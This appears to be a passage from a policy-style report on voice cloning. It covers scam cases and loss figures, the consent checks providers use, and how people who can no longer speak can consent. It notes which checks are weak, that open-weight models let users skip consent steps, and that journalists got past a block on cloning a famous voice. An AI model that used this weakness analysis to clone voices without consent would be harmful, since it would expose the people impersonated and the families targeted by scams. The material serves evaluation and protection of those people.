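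Players in the online game improved slightly with practice, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and then levelled off. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not make them better at detecting those voices. Neither result supports teaching the public to listen for fakes as a main defence, whereas checking the speaker's identity through another channel works even when the copy is perfect.

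### How firmly do the known cases involve cloning?

In 2025 a New York man was sentenced to four to eight years in prison for his part in a scam that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee presents this as a voice-cloning case. The evidence for cloning is what the victims heard, and one described a call with "my son's voice full of terror". Hassan cites no recording or software recovered by investigators.

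Victims may be right that a voice was cloned, but recognising it is weak evidence of cloning. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of voice evidence, recommends that wherever synthesis is plausible, experts consider it alongside the possibility that a different person sounded similar. A crying stranger who says "Mum, it's me" may fool a frightened mother without any software, because the caller's story tells her whose voice to expect. Such scams fooled people before cloning was available. The evidence of cloning has the same weakness in Del Mastro's case and in the calls in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, where police looked into dozens of reports in 2024. Those calls deceived at least two residents, one of whom paid $5,000.

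Two business cases are somewhat better supported. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers after a call in what seemed to be a client's voice. Forbes reported the following year that police had found that the thieves cloned the client's voice. A police finding is stronger evidence than a victim's impression, although Hassan does not explain how the police reached it. In 2019 a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 after a call that seemed to come from his boss. The Washington Post's headline at the time described voice-mimicking software as only "reportedly" involved.

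The strongest evidence comes from the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, before which thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. A magician said that a political consultant had paid him to make the recording, and Barrington and colleagues identify the tool as ElevenLabs. Because the call was a recording sent to many people, others could keep and examine it. A fake family emergency call usually reaches one person who has no reason to record it, so there may be nothing to test afterwards.

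### What the official figures count

The main official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025, IC3 labelled 22,364 complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. The table shows some of the larger or more relevant categories.

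| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Confidence and romance, including family emergencies | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the money. Some of those schemes use cloned voices of celebrities or chief executives, but others use chatbots, fake videos or no AI at all. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, describes investment scams that promise victims an AI will trade cryptocurrency for them. A complaint about such a scam would mention AI and so be labeled as AI-related, even if the trading program never existed.

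The label also misses cases because victims who don't suspect a clone won't mention one, and the better the clone, the less likely they are to suspect it. The FBI similarly thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise that AI was involved. The $893 million could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of AI fraud, and it is not a measure of voice cloning.

No agency appears to publish a count of frauds that used a cloned voice. The closest figure is the FBI's for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025. The FBI describes cloning as the method but does not say that anyone checked for it, so some callers may have used their own voices. The bureau also gives each complaint a single crime type, so a fake kidnapping with a ransom demand could be counted as extortion instead. The total covers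 only people who reported the loss, and Benda notes that older victims often keep quiet because they fear relatives will question their ability to manage their own money.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives a much larger figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025 (FTC, 2026). This covers anyone who pretends to be someone else, by text, email, phone, social media or search result. Fake banks and other businesses took nearly $1 billion of it, and fake government agencies took about $920 million. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%. An FTC consumer notice (2026) attributes this partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. About four in five people who reported an imposter scam had lost nothing (Quartz, 2026). The FTC's total may include many scams that used cloned voices, but the figures don't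 show how many.

### Estimates and forecasts

Because so many victims don't report fraud, some organisations try to estimate the losses missing from official figures. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, and that AI-enabled fraud cost them $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. Multiplying may correct for unreported losses, but it also multiplies any losses wrongly labelled "AI related", such as those from investment schemes that were merely promoted as using AI. The multiplier is also very uncertain. Winters puts the true cost of scams at between 7 and 25 times the reported losses, and a factor of 25 would raise the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses to about $22 billion.

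Deloitte, a consulting firm, predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in fraud losses in the United States by 2027. That forecast is the top of a range and covers fake documents and video as well as voices. People reported a total of $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, including losses that didn't involve AI. Deloitte's forecast could still turn out to be right if unreported losses are large enough.

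Totals from companies that sell fraud detection need even more caution. Such a company sees only its own customers, who may have bought the product because they were already under attack. It may count attempts instead of losses, and it may count every call its software flags. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would report 10,000 false cases for every million genuine calls it screens. The company also earns more when people are worried. These totals can be evidence that a problem exists, but readers cannot judge its size from them without knowing how they were calculated.

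The trend in reported losses doesn't show how much AI has contributed either. Winters writes that scam losses have exploded since generative AI became widely available, which he dates to the end of 2023. The FBI figures he cites put losses at $3.5 billion in 2019, $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Losses nearly doubled between 2019 and 2021, before anyone could buy a convincing clone for a few dollars a month. They grew by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2025, though the increase in dollars was larger. AI may have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off, but these figures can't show that.

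## How do providers check that the speaker agreed to be copied?

A voice-cloning company can act when a customer uploads a recording, before banks and families have to deal with the cloned voice. At that point the company has only an account and an audio file, and the speaker may be the customer, a relative or a stranger. Companies use several checks to tell these cases apart, but each establishes less than consent. For example, a check may show only that someone with a matching voice recently spoke into a microphone.

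### Taking the customer's word

The simplest check is self-attestation, in which the customer states that the speaker has agreed. According to ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*, the customer uploads or records a minute or two of audio, names the voice, confirms having the right and consent to clone it, and clicks save. Nobody contacts the speaker, so the confirmation shows that someone using the account claimed to have consent, but not that the claim is true.

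A tick box where users confirm that they have the speaker's permission offers some protection. A false statement gives the company grounds to close the account and gives the speaker evidence in a later dispute. The box may also stop people who hadn't thought about permission, such as a colleague making a joke birthday message, but it will not deter someone planning fraud.

The same light checks help patients who have lost their voices. A husband who has found one usable clip of his wife's old voice can upload it and have a clone within minutes, and she does not have to prove her consent in a voice she no longer has.

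ElevenLabs' own documents conflict on whether instant clones get more than this. Its technical explainer, *Voice cloning*, describes a voice verification step for both instant and professional clones. *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, an article by Limebear on ElevenLabs' website, lists only "consent confirmation" for instant clones. The steps above match Limebear's account, and so does a November 2026 guide by Fora Soft, a software firm. The explainer is probably wrong, or it describes a step that customers meet only when ElevenLabs' software flags a voice.

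### Reading a new sentence aloud

In a live reading, the provider records the speaker straight from the microphone instead of accepting a file. Someone could still play an old recording into the microphone, so the provider generates a new sentence to be read aloud and uses speech recognition software to check the words. An old recording will almost certainly not contain them. Because anyone could read the sentence, the provider also computes a speaker embedding from the reading and compares it with the uploaded recordings. If all these checks succeed, someone who sounds like the person in the uploaded recordings has probably just said the required words.

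Saygili and colleagues describe one such check in unusual detail in the Alania-2 report. The speaker opens a web page and reads aloud a sentence that the software has put together, one of roughly three million it could have produced. Each sentence is valid for only a quarter of an hour. The reading must pass both speech recognition and a voice comparison before the company will build a professional clone. In one live test, a different person's reading scored 0.20, below the threshold of 0.45, and the system rejected it within three seconds. The company asks for separate consent to the voice comparison and never stores the embeddings.

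The comparison can't be used to distinguish a speaker from a good copy, since the company's own instant clones score well above 0.45. The company therefore blocks its software from generating any sentence that a speaker is currently due to read, but this rule covers only its own service.

For instant clones, Saygili and colleagues require only the customer's statement, and they write that it is the only safeguard against misuse. They have no watermark yet and no specific policy on public figures, but they plan to add live verification to instant clones. For now, the strictest check applies to their slower product, the professional clone, as it does at ElevenLabs. A professional clone is a closer copy, but Barrington and colleagues found that strangers usually mistake an instant clone for the real speaker too.

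ElevenLabs calls its live reading a voice captcha. The customer records short samples, which the company compares with the longer recordings. Fora Soft adds that the reading has a time limit. Customers who fail every attempt can wait 24 hours or write to support staff, who reset the attempts if everything looks correct. ElevenLabs' help page *Voice cloning*, which gives these rules, advises customers to match the sound and speaking style of the audio they uploaded. This is easy for an audiobook narrator, hard for someone whose recordings are ten years old and whose speech has begun to slur, and impossible for someone who can no longer speak. The next section covers the options for people who can no longer speak.

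The company also lets customers make professional clones only of their own voices, even if another person has agreed to be cloned. The other person must open their own account, pass the reading there and share the clone through a private link.

ElevenLabs acknowledges that its captcha cannot guarantee that a recording belongs to the customer, only that the customer was present and taking part. Passing it also doesn't show that the speaker understood the test. A grandson could ask his grandmother to read a sentence into his phone, and she would pass without knowing what it was for.

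### Putting the consent into the sentence

*Voice Cloning with Consent* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes a "voice consent gate". Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published the gate in October 2025 as a demonstration with code that developers can copy. A language model writes two short sentences on the spot, and the speaker reads them into a microphone. In one, the speaker consents to the use of their voice with a named cloning model. The other is about something everyday, such as the weather or coffee, and adds vowels and consonants that the cloning model needs in the recording. If speech recognition finds that the spoken words match the sentences, the cloning model starts, using that same recording as its reference.

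Hugging Face's demonstration of a consent gate cleverly uses one recording as both the proof of consent and the sample for cloning. The gate does not need to compare voices, because an impostor who reads the consent sentence clones only his own voice. Hugging Face also suggests a version in which the speaker consents to the use of older recordings. That would be far more useful to patients, but it would have to compare the reading with the recordings, which the demonstration does not do.

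Hugging Face admits that someone could fool its consent gate by generating the required sentence with another speech model. It suggests that later versions might compare speaker embeddings or look for signs that the audio came from a live microphone. Comparing embeddings would do little against a good clone. Evidence of live capture would help more, as would a spoof detector, though a later section covers how reliable these detectors are. Anyone who copies the code can also leave the gate out, so it works only if the developer chooses to include it.

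Other companies combine these parts differently. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes a single-use phrase that the speaker reads aloud. The company checks the words, compares the voice with the sample and keeps the recording as proof. The video company HeyGen requires verified consent from the person whose voice it clones, and both software and people review what customers upload and generate. According to BeyondWords' *Instant voice cloning*, the speaker can either record a statement or upload one, so the company can't be sure the speech is live. BeyondWords also accepts written contracts as supporting evidence. A contract can set out what the clone may say, for whom and for how long, which reading tests don't cover.

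### Checking the customer

Some checks concern the person paying. According to its *An update on our preparation for elections*, ElevenLabs requires contact and payment details from everyone who uses its cloning tools, and uses those details to block accounts linked to fraud or to high-risk places. Speechify offers cloning only on paid plans. A payment card is not evidence that the speaker agreed, and a criminal may use a stolen one. Payment details are mainly useful for tracing misuse afterwards. ElevenLabs states that it can trace any audio its models generate to the user responsible, and a real card would help the police identify that user much more than a disposable email address would.

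Identification works best against people who have something to lose. A relative who clones a father's voice to get into his bank account would have to use their own name or explain whose card they used. Employers face a similar risk of misuse by staff. Fora Soft reports that since 26 October 2026, ElevenLabs has let only team members with a specific permission create clones, so a company can limit cloning to the people who hold the consent records.

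Other providers approve customers before giving them access to the tool. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, a model that copied a voice from a 15-second sample, it gave access only to a small group of partners. They had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and could not let their own users create voices. One partner, a hospital group, used a video made for a school project to copy the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Microsoft and Google also adopted customer approval for their custom voices, along with a recorded statement from the speaker. Microsoft's statement includes the speaker's name and the company that will use the voice, which ties the agreement to that company. Both providers use set wording, which is weaker evidence of when the speaker agreed than a freshly generated sentence would be.

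When a person has to approve a voice clone, they can ask questions, ring the speaker, read a contract or notice that a story makes no sense. This review is slow and expensive, and it favours hospitals and film studios over a family trying to copy a relative's voice with an old phone in the week before an operation. Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse* describes a similar approach, in which the company obtains consent and moderates content. The method suits a company with few customers and large projects better than one that sells clones for a few dollars each.

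### Blocking famous voices

ElevenLabs also refuses to clone certain people, whatever the customer declares. Its page *What are No-Go Voices?* describes the aim as restricting clones that approximate the voices of prominent public figures, and its election update reports hundreds of blocked voices, including those of candidates, officials and celebrities. The company introduced the block after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that journalists could still clone the president's voice under the first version of the block.

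The block also affects people who use ElevenLabs through other companies. Sync, for example, gets its speech from ElevenLabs. Its *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service"* (2026) explains the error that Sync's users see when ElevenLabs flags a voice as possibly famous.

A list of this kind has a statistical problem. Suppose it holds 300 voices, and suppose the software mistakes two different people for one in 0.45% of comparisons, the rate that Saygili and colleagues measured for their own system. The software has to compare every new customer's voice with all 300. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

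1 − 0.9955³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about three ordinary customers in four would sound like somebody on the list. Real comparisons are not independent, and ElevenLabs may use quite different software, but any operator has to set a far stricter threshold for a long list than for a single comparison. A stricter threshold lets more imperfect copies of listed people through. A longer list makes the problem worse, so the method cannot grow to cover everyone. It would have done nothing for Deborah Del Mastro's daughter.

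### Keeping the clone on the owner's device

Apple's Personal Voice avoids having to identify the customer by building the clone on the speaker's own phone, tablet or computer. The owner reads prompts from the screen, the device trains the voice, and the owner decides which apps may use it. Company employees cannot listen to the recordings, and a thief cannot steal the clone by breaking into a cloning company's servers.

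Requiring the speaker to read prompts aloud makes it hard to build the voice from old clips. This protects people whose recordings are online, but it excludes patients who start after they can no longer read the prompts. Once the voice exists, the protection depends on who can unlock the device. Relatives and carers often can, and many people with ALS need them to have that access.

Voice cloning that runs on a device can still be unsafe. The small model ZONOS3-Mini also runs on a phone, but it can copy anyone from a short reference recording. Apple's version is safer because Apple controls the device and the recording step, while a developer who publishes a model for others to run controls neither.

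### What happened when outsiders tried the tools

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a study of six voice cloning services. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement. Descript and Resemble AI required customers to speak a specific phrase before creating a clone.

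The researchers also looked at what each company knew about its customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name, an email address or both. Descript checked for the speaker's consent but hardly checked the customer, while ElevenLabs checked the customer but hardly checked for consent.

Consumer Reports showed that in early 2025 a stranger with no technical skill could clone someone's voice from online audio using several well-known products. The news site Proof had already reported in June 2024 that AI tools made it easy to clone a person's voice without consent. The Consumer Reports result of four out of six is not an estimate of how much of the market is unprotected, because the organization chose cheap or free services that represented a range of practices and tested them with one person's voice. It also did not set out to measure how hard the two phrase checks were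 to get past.

Consumer Reports asked companies to confirm consent with a unique script, collect credit card details, watermark their output, offer a tool for detecting that output, and block cloning of influential people's voices. It also proposed that software refuse phrases common in scams, and that companies consider supervising the cloning instead of letting customers do it themselves.

Speechify has changed the most since the test. Its new procedure requires a matched reading for each clone, and Speechify says it does not accept permission relayed by someone else. Some existing customers can still use the old route, in which a developer's software submits a name and an email address as the consent record. Speechify promises to announce a date for switching it off. A later section covers the complaint against the company.

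ElevenLabs still accepts a statement for instant clones, more likely because a live reading would turn away customers with legitimate uses than because of technical limits. Those customers include a producer who has a narrator's written permission or a family with an old video. A live check can work with a short sample, since Speechify's *instant voice cloning* needs only 10 to 30 seconds of speech, and it can be fast, since Alania-2 rejected its impostor within three seconds. Speechify's new rule requires a live reading anyway, which could exclude patients who cannot read the phrase.

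### Which misuse each check stops

The ratings below are based on how each procedure works, because companies rarely publish how many unauthorized attempts their checks stop. The last column covers the case where someone can already produce the target's voice with other software.

| Check | Stranger with an online clip | Relative with recordings | Person with another cloning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
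| Self-attestation | Weak | Weak, but leaves a false statement from a known person | Weak |
| Microphone only, no uploads | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| New sentence, without comparing voices | Weak if the clone uses other recordings; strong if it uses the reading itself | Same | Weak |
| New sentence matched to the recordings | Strong | Strong, unless the speaker reads it under pressure or without understanding | Uncertain; depends on spotting synthetic speech |
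| Blocked public voices | Moderate for famous people, none for others | None for most families | None outside the service |
| Payment and contact details | Moderate; stolen details weaken it | Moderate to strong, because police can trace the account | None if the person never opens an account |
| Human review or approved customers | Strong | Moderate; a relative may have a convincing story | None if the person never applies |
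| Clone built and kept on the owner's device | Strong | Moderate; depends on who can unlock the device | None |

Relatives are the hardest case to judge because they are also the people most likely to help a patient. A daughter who uploads her mother's voicemail messages may be trying to restore her mother's speech or to empty her mother's bank account. The recordings and the daughter's access to them are the same in both cases, and only her mother's agreement differs, so a company that relies on the daughter's word cannot tell which it is.

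### When the software is free to download

The entries in the last column are mostly weak because a provider can check only the people who use its service. Several developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The Qwen models that need three seconds of audio are an example. No provider then sees the recording, and the user can remove any consent step in the software.

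A fraudster also doesn't give up much quality by switching from a commercial system to an open one. HeyGen's researchers write that the best systems of each kind now differ by fractions of a percent in character error rate on speech read from a script. Character error rate measures whether listeners get the right words, not whether the voice resembles its owner, but a short scam call doesn't need a perfect likeness.

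Provider checks are still useful. Brookman argues that in the vast majority of the cases he describes, scammers used commercial tools, many of them free or cheap, rather than building their own. This is his judgement rather than a count, and victims usually can't tell which software a caller used. But the Biden call fits his view, since the people behind it used ElevenLabs even though open models already existed. Running a model at home takes some skill and suitable hardware, and a criminal who can get a clone from a website in five minutes has little reason to do so.

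Checks therefore make copying a voice without consent harder for people who would otherwise use a provider. A fraudster who does use one may leave evidence, such as a payment record, a login, a false declaration and copies of the audio, and someone who is turned away may leave a failed reading. Someone who runs a model offline leaves no record with anyone else. How much fraud the checks prevent depends on how many of the people turned away then install a model themselves, and neither Brookman nor the providers give a figure for that.

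Honest users can also bypass providers' checks by running an open model themselves. The hospital in the tongue-cancer study cloned its patients' voices this way, on a workstation with no internet connection, so no cloning company could check for consent. Doctors can ask patients face to face and record the answer in their notes, which is better evidence of consent than most websites collect. But that depends on the hospital, since the software would run without consent.

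### Changing one's mind

Speakers who consent to a voice clone are agreeing to speech that nobody has written yet, so they need a way to withdraw consent. A narrator may fall out with a publisher, or a woman who lent her voice to a friend may dislike what the friend uses it to say. HeyGen has the simplest rule, which lets people whose voices it has cloned ask for the clones to be removed at any time.

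ElevenLabs lets customers make professional clones only of themselves, so the speaker controls the original clone and shares access to it. An instant clone of another person's voice stays in the customer's account, and the speaker may not know it exists. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, links to a form for reporting unauthorised use of one's voice. The company can then remove content or close the account, and the customer can appeal. The form helps people who have discovered a clone, usually because they or someone they know heard it.

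The English therapists at KM CAT advise patients who speak with a donated voice to hold the account login themselves, so that nobody can take the voice away. But ElevenLabs requires a donor's professional clone to be in the donor's account. If a patient quarrels with the sister who donated the voice, the sister could presumably end the sharing. She has a right to withdraw, but the patient would lose the voice she uses to talk to her children. Donors and patients would do well to agree before recording on a notice period long enough for the patient to build a replacement.

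Deleting a clone also may not delete everything made from it. Terms.Law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say* describes the terms as giving the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use a customer's voice to train models and improve services. By that account, ElevenLabs deletes raw recordings after three years of inactivity but keeps models derived from them permanently, and promises not to sell the voice by itself without permission. This is an outside summary, so the current terms are a better guide for anyone about to upload a voice. Saygili and colleagues' company deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training but keeps the trained clone for the customer to use.

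Speechify keeps the recording of the speaker's reading as proof of consent. A speaker who changes her mind may want every recording deleted, but the company needs that one to show that she once agreed. A reasonable compromise would be to keep it under restricted access and use it only as proof.

None of these procedures can undo speech that has already been generated. Fora Soft notes that audio generated on a paid ElevenLabs plan keeps its commercial licence after the customer cancels. A provider can stop generating speech in a cloned voice, but it cannot recall an audiobook that people have already bought, or a clone that somebody made with an open model.

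## How can someone who can no longer speak give consent?

The strictest check that cloning companies use requires the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, live. Someone whose larynx has been removed can't do this. Someone whose ALS affects the tongue may read the sentence and still fail, partly because speech recognition handles unusual speech poorly. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (Atemnkeng, Boudreault and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which commercial software had word error rates above 70% for deaf speakers, even highly intelligible ones.

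Some people with altered speech can still pass ElevenLabs' reading test. In *An AI voice can improve quality of life for people with ALS*, Neva describes her husband Todd, whose speech had become soft and nasal. Although he had over four hours of good recordings from an audiobook and some radio spots, he needed help and several attempts to pass. Charities therefore advise people with ALS to make a professional clone while they still sound like themselves. ElevenLabs has a different procedure for people who can no longer do this.

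### Documents instead of a reading

ElevenLabs calls this procedure manual verification. The patient uploads old recordings as usual, then sends documents instead of reading aloud. The *FAQs* of the Scott-Morgan Foundation, a charity that distributes free ElevenLabs licences, list a photo ID, a signed ElevenLabs form and a doctor's letter confirming ALS. The New Zealand charity TalkLink asks for much the same in its guide *How to make an ElevenLabs professional voice clone* (2026), and suggests trying the reading first if the patient has just recorded the samples.

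The passport shows a name and a face, and the doctor's letter describes an illness, but neither shows that the voice in the recordings is the patient's. Only the form links the voice to the patient, and it is the patient's own statement. A stranger would still have to steal or forge an identity document and a medical letter, which is much harder than ticking a box. But a relative may already have the passport, the hospital letters and the recordings.

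An old video that shows the patient's face while they talk would let a reviewer match the speaker to the photo ID. The doctor could also add a sentence confirming that the patient, asked in private, wants the clone. ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* allows several files and a written explanation, so both could be included.

Neva also describes a couple who went through the paperwork. The husband could no longer speak, but his former employer had hours of recordings from his work as a trainer. His wife sent extra forms, a doctor's statement that his speech was unintelligible, and proof of her identity. Her identity document would help the police if someone misused the clone, but it does not show what he wanted. He was delighted, though, and was soon sending the voice to friends by text message.

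The own-voice rule in ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* allowed the wife's request only if she was acting for her husband and the clone was his. The company mostly has to trust that both were true.

### Who vouches for the patient

Patients can also apply for a free account, which involves a separate check. According to ElevenLabs' *Expanding access*, approved applicants get a five-year licence that can be extended. The International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *How To Apply for the ElevenLabs Impact Program* (2026) explains that the patient chooses a partner organisation that covers their country and condition, then emails it evidence of the condition and the contact details of a speech therapist or other health professional. The partner approves or rejects the application, usually within a day or two, without ElevenLabs seeing it.

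Most of the partners that handle these applications are charities, but ElevenLabs also lists Tobii Dynavox, which makes communication aids. In Britain, the MND Association gives a registration code to the patient or a professional supporting them.

This protects privacy better than the Scott-Morgan Foundation's *Terms of Service* (2024), under which applicants agreed to release health information to ElevenLabs so it could check their eligibility. Patients who need manual verification still have to send ElevenLabs a medical letter. The foundation's terms also let "a caretaker" register without requiring legal authority to act for the patient, so a newly hired aide could register as well as a spouse.

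| Substitute for the reading | What it supports | Who is trusted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID | The name on the request belongs to a real person | Whoever uploads it | Whether that person knows about the request |
| Signed form | Someone has declared that the patient owns the voice and agrees | Whoever signed | Who that was, if the patient cannot hold a pen |
| Doctor's letter | The patient is ill or cannot speak clearly | The doctor | Whether the patient wants a clone |
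| Partner's approval | The patient qualifies for a free licence | The partner and the named clinician | Whose voice is in the recordings |
| Carer's ID | Who made the request | The carer | What the patient wants |

### Being able to decide

To give informed consent, a person must have the capacity to decide, learn what matters about the decision, and agree freely. *Cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease*, a report from a medical symposium, divides capacity into four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating its consequences, reasoning about it, and expressing a choice. Losing speech takes away one way of expressing a choice but doesn't affect the other three abilities.

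Doctors assess capacity for each decision separately. Someone might be unable to weigh the risks of a breathing tube but able to decide about a voice clone. To consent to a clone, the patient has to understand that software will speak any typed text in their voice, that other people could use it if they got into the account, and that the patient can have it deleted. In a study in the International Neuropsychological Society's *INS NYC 2024 Program* (2024), researchers adapted a standard interview to test consent to a feeding tube and gave it to 14 people with ALS and 14 matched controls. Nobody appears to have adapted such an interview to voice cloning.

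ALS can affect thinking as well as movement. *Alzheimer's Disease Co‐Pathology and Cognitive Impairment in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a 2026 study, classified 192 patients. About 41% had no cognitive or behavioural impairment, 44% had some impairment without dementia, and 15% had frontotemporal dementia, which can change a person's behaviour, judgement or language. On the screening test, patients most often had trouble with verbal fluency, such as quickly listing words that begin with a given letter. Impairment is more common in advanced disease and in people with speech and swallowing problems, who are also the most likely to need manual verification.

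Most of these patients can probably still decide whether to have their voice copied. Özkaya's *ALS Patients Make Appropriate Decisions About Medical Care, Study Suggests* describes a German study of 169 patients, in which Sarah Böhm and colleagues concluded that mild cognitive impairment might not justify asking someone else to decide. The patients came from an outpatient clinic, so the result may not hold for people who are too ill to travel. *Discussing personalized prognosis in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a guide for doctors, cautions that even frontotemporal dementia does not necessarily remove the capacity to decide.

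The *Iranian clinical practice guideline for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* recommends evaluating capacity every six months with the Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen. The screen can identify people who need a closer assessment, but it doesn't test whether they understand what a voice clone is. A British clinician interviewed for *‘An Unimaginable Challenge’*, a 2025 study of decisions about ventilation, described a more direct method, which is to explain the decision, check that the patient understands it, and check later that they remember it and still give the same answer.

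People who lose their speech can also lose language. *End-of-life care in a psychiatric hospital* describes Mrs S, 55, who communicated by writing after ALS affected her speech. She then developed dementia and had trouble producing and understanding language. A typed "yes" from someone in her position may not mean they understood the question.

### Answering without a voice

Most people who have lost their speech can still type, if only with their eyes. A sentence they compose themselves, such as "I want Anna to copy my old voice for my tablet", is better evidence than a ticked box because it shows what they think they are agreeing to. A witness or a short video is still needed to show who typed it. A company could also adapt the live reading by showing the patient a new sentence and asking for a video of them typing it. That would show that the patient was present and taking part, though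 not that the recordings are of their voice.

Other patients can only signal yes or no, for example by blinking. A clinician first needs to check that the signal is reliable, and can do so by asking ten questions with known answers, mixing yes and no at random. If the blinks were random, the chance of ten correct answers would be 1 in 1,024, and the chance of at least nine would be about 1%. The clinician can then ask about the voice clone in two opposite forms, "Do you want this?" and "Would you rather we didn't?", and repeat both on another day. Someone who blinks yes to everything will contradict themselves. Preferably, someone other than the relative who wants the clone should read the blinks.

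Late in ALS, some people on ventilators lose control of their eyes as well. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* describes how hard it is to confirm that someone has understood an explanation when they are partly or completely locked in, meaning awake but almost or entirely unable to move. A brain implant may help, but if its output is unreliable, any assessment of their capacity to consent based on it is unreliable too.

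Patients should also agree to how the clone sounds. Some companies will remove slurring, and a relative might assume that the clearest version is best. Atemnkeng and colleagues ran design workshops and interviews with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and argue that the user must decide whether a clone keeps or softens a deaf accent. Many of these users can't check the clone by ear, so they need a trusted listener or a visual way to check it before they approve it.

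### Deciding in advance

A patient who decides soon after diagnosis can avoid many of these problems. *Voice banking*, published by the professional body for British speech therapists, the Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists, recommends early referral, partly because it is easier to discuss future decisions while the patient can still talk. The patient can pass the live reading and also make a dated video explaining what they want and why. The video would let a later reviewer see and hear the patient speak.

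Some patients with ALS plan for losing the ability to communicate, but often without much help. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS*, a 2026 review, cites a German survey of advance directives, documents that set out a person's wishes for future care. In the survey, 48% of directives gave loss of communication as a reason to stop life-prolonging treatment, but only 44% of cases had documented counselling by a doctor. Someone who writes instructions for the use of their voice without advice could easily leave out who may use it and when that use should end.

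A newly diagnosed patient also can't know how their old voice will feel to them later. The tongue-cancer patients described earlier recognised their clones but were often uncomfortable hearing them. The RCSLT adds that some people record while their speech is healthy and then choose not to use the result. It therefore makes sense for patients to agree first to building and storing the clone, and to decide whether to use it when they need it. Bridging Voice similarly advises making the clone early and saving it until it is needed. If a patient who can still decide changes their mind, the new decision should replace the old document.

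### When somebody else decides

If a patient lacks capacity, a legal representative may be able to decide for them, though the rules differ between countries. The representative should try to choose what the patient would have chosen, which is hard for someone who misses the voice. The RCSLT cites interviews with two people with motor neurone disease, which suggested that families may value a banked voice more than its user does. In the tongue-cancer study, relatives also rated the clones more favourably than patients did.

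Waiting to clone the voice usually does little harm. The patient can use a stock voice while the family looks for old recordings and any sign of what the patient wanted, and the family can store those recordings without cloning anything. Relatives have a much weaker case for cloning if the patient can't communicate at all. A communication aid speaks what its user selects, so a patient who can't reliably signal yes or no can't use one, and any words the clone spoke would be the relatives' own.

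TalkLink's *Eleven Labs* (2025) limits its programme to adults, but children also lose their speech, and some are born with conditions that prevent it. Parents would normally give permission, and a child old enough to understand should have a say too. A clone of an eight-year-old's voice won't suit a teenager, so consent can be sought again each time the clone is replaced.

A child who has never spoken needs a donated voice, and the closest match in age and accent may be a brother or sister. The parents would then be consenting for both children, while badly wanting one of them to have a voice. An independent adult, such as the speech therapist, should ask the donor in private and make it easy to refuse.

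### What a donor agrees to

An adult who donates her voice agrees to a few hours of recording and to other people hearing a voice much like hers say things she did not choose, perhaps in an argument with her own family. She should know whether the patient will use the voice only in conversation or also at work and online, and whether anyone may alter it. The KM CAT Service advises that donors have all the facts about the time and commitment involved, and that patients plan how they will preview the voice. It also advises that the patient hold the login, but this doesn't cover a donor who changes her mind.

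A patient loses access to a shared professional clone when the donor stops sharing it, according to ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?* ElevenLabs offers notice periods of up to two years, but only for voices in its public library, which strangers can also use. For a privately shared voice, any notice period is only a promise between donor and patient. Anyone who has the link to such a voice can also add it to their own account.

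The patient could instead use the donor's recordings to make an instant clone in his own account. The donor could then withdraw her voice only by asking him to delete the clone or by reporting it to ElevenLabs. A voice that runs on the patient's device, such as Acapela's, would be even harder for her to withdraw.

The patient's claim to keep using the voice grows stronger as he comes to depend on it, but the donor keeps some rights. A fair written agreement would let her immediately stop any use she never accepted, such as advertising, and would apply the notice period only to his everyday speech. It should also specify who pays, since a healthy donor would probably not qualify for a free licence and needs at least ElevenLabs' Creator plan to make and share a professional clone.

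### Who holds the password

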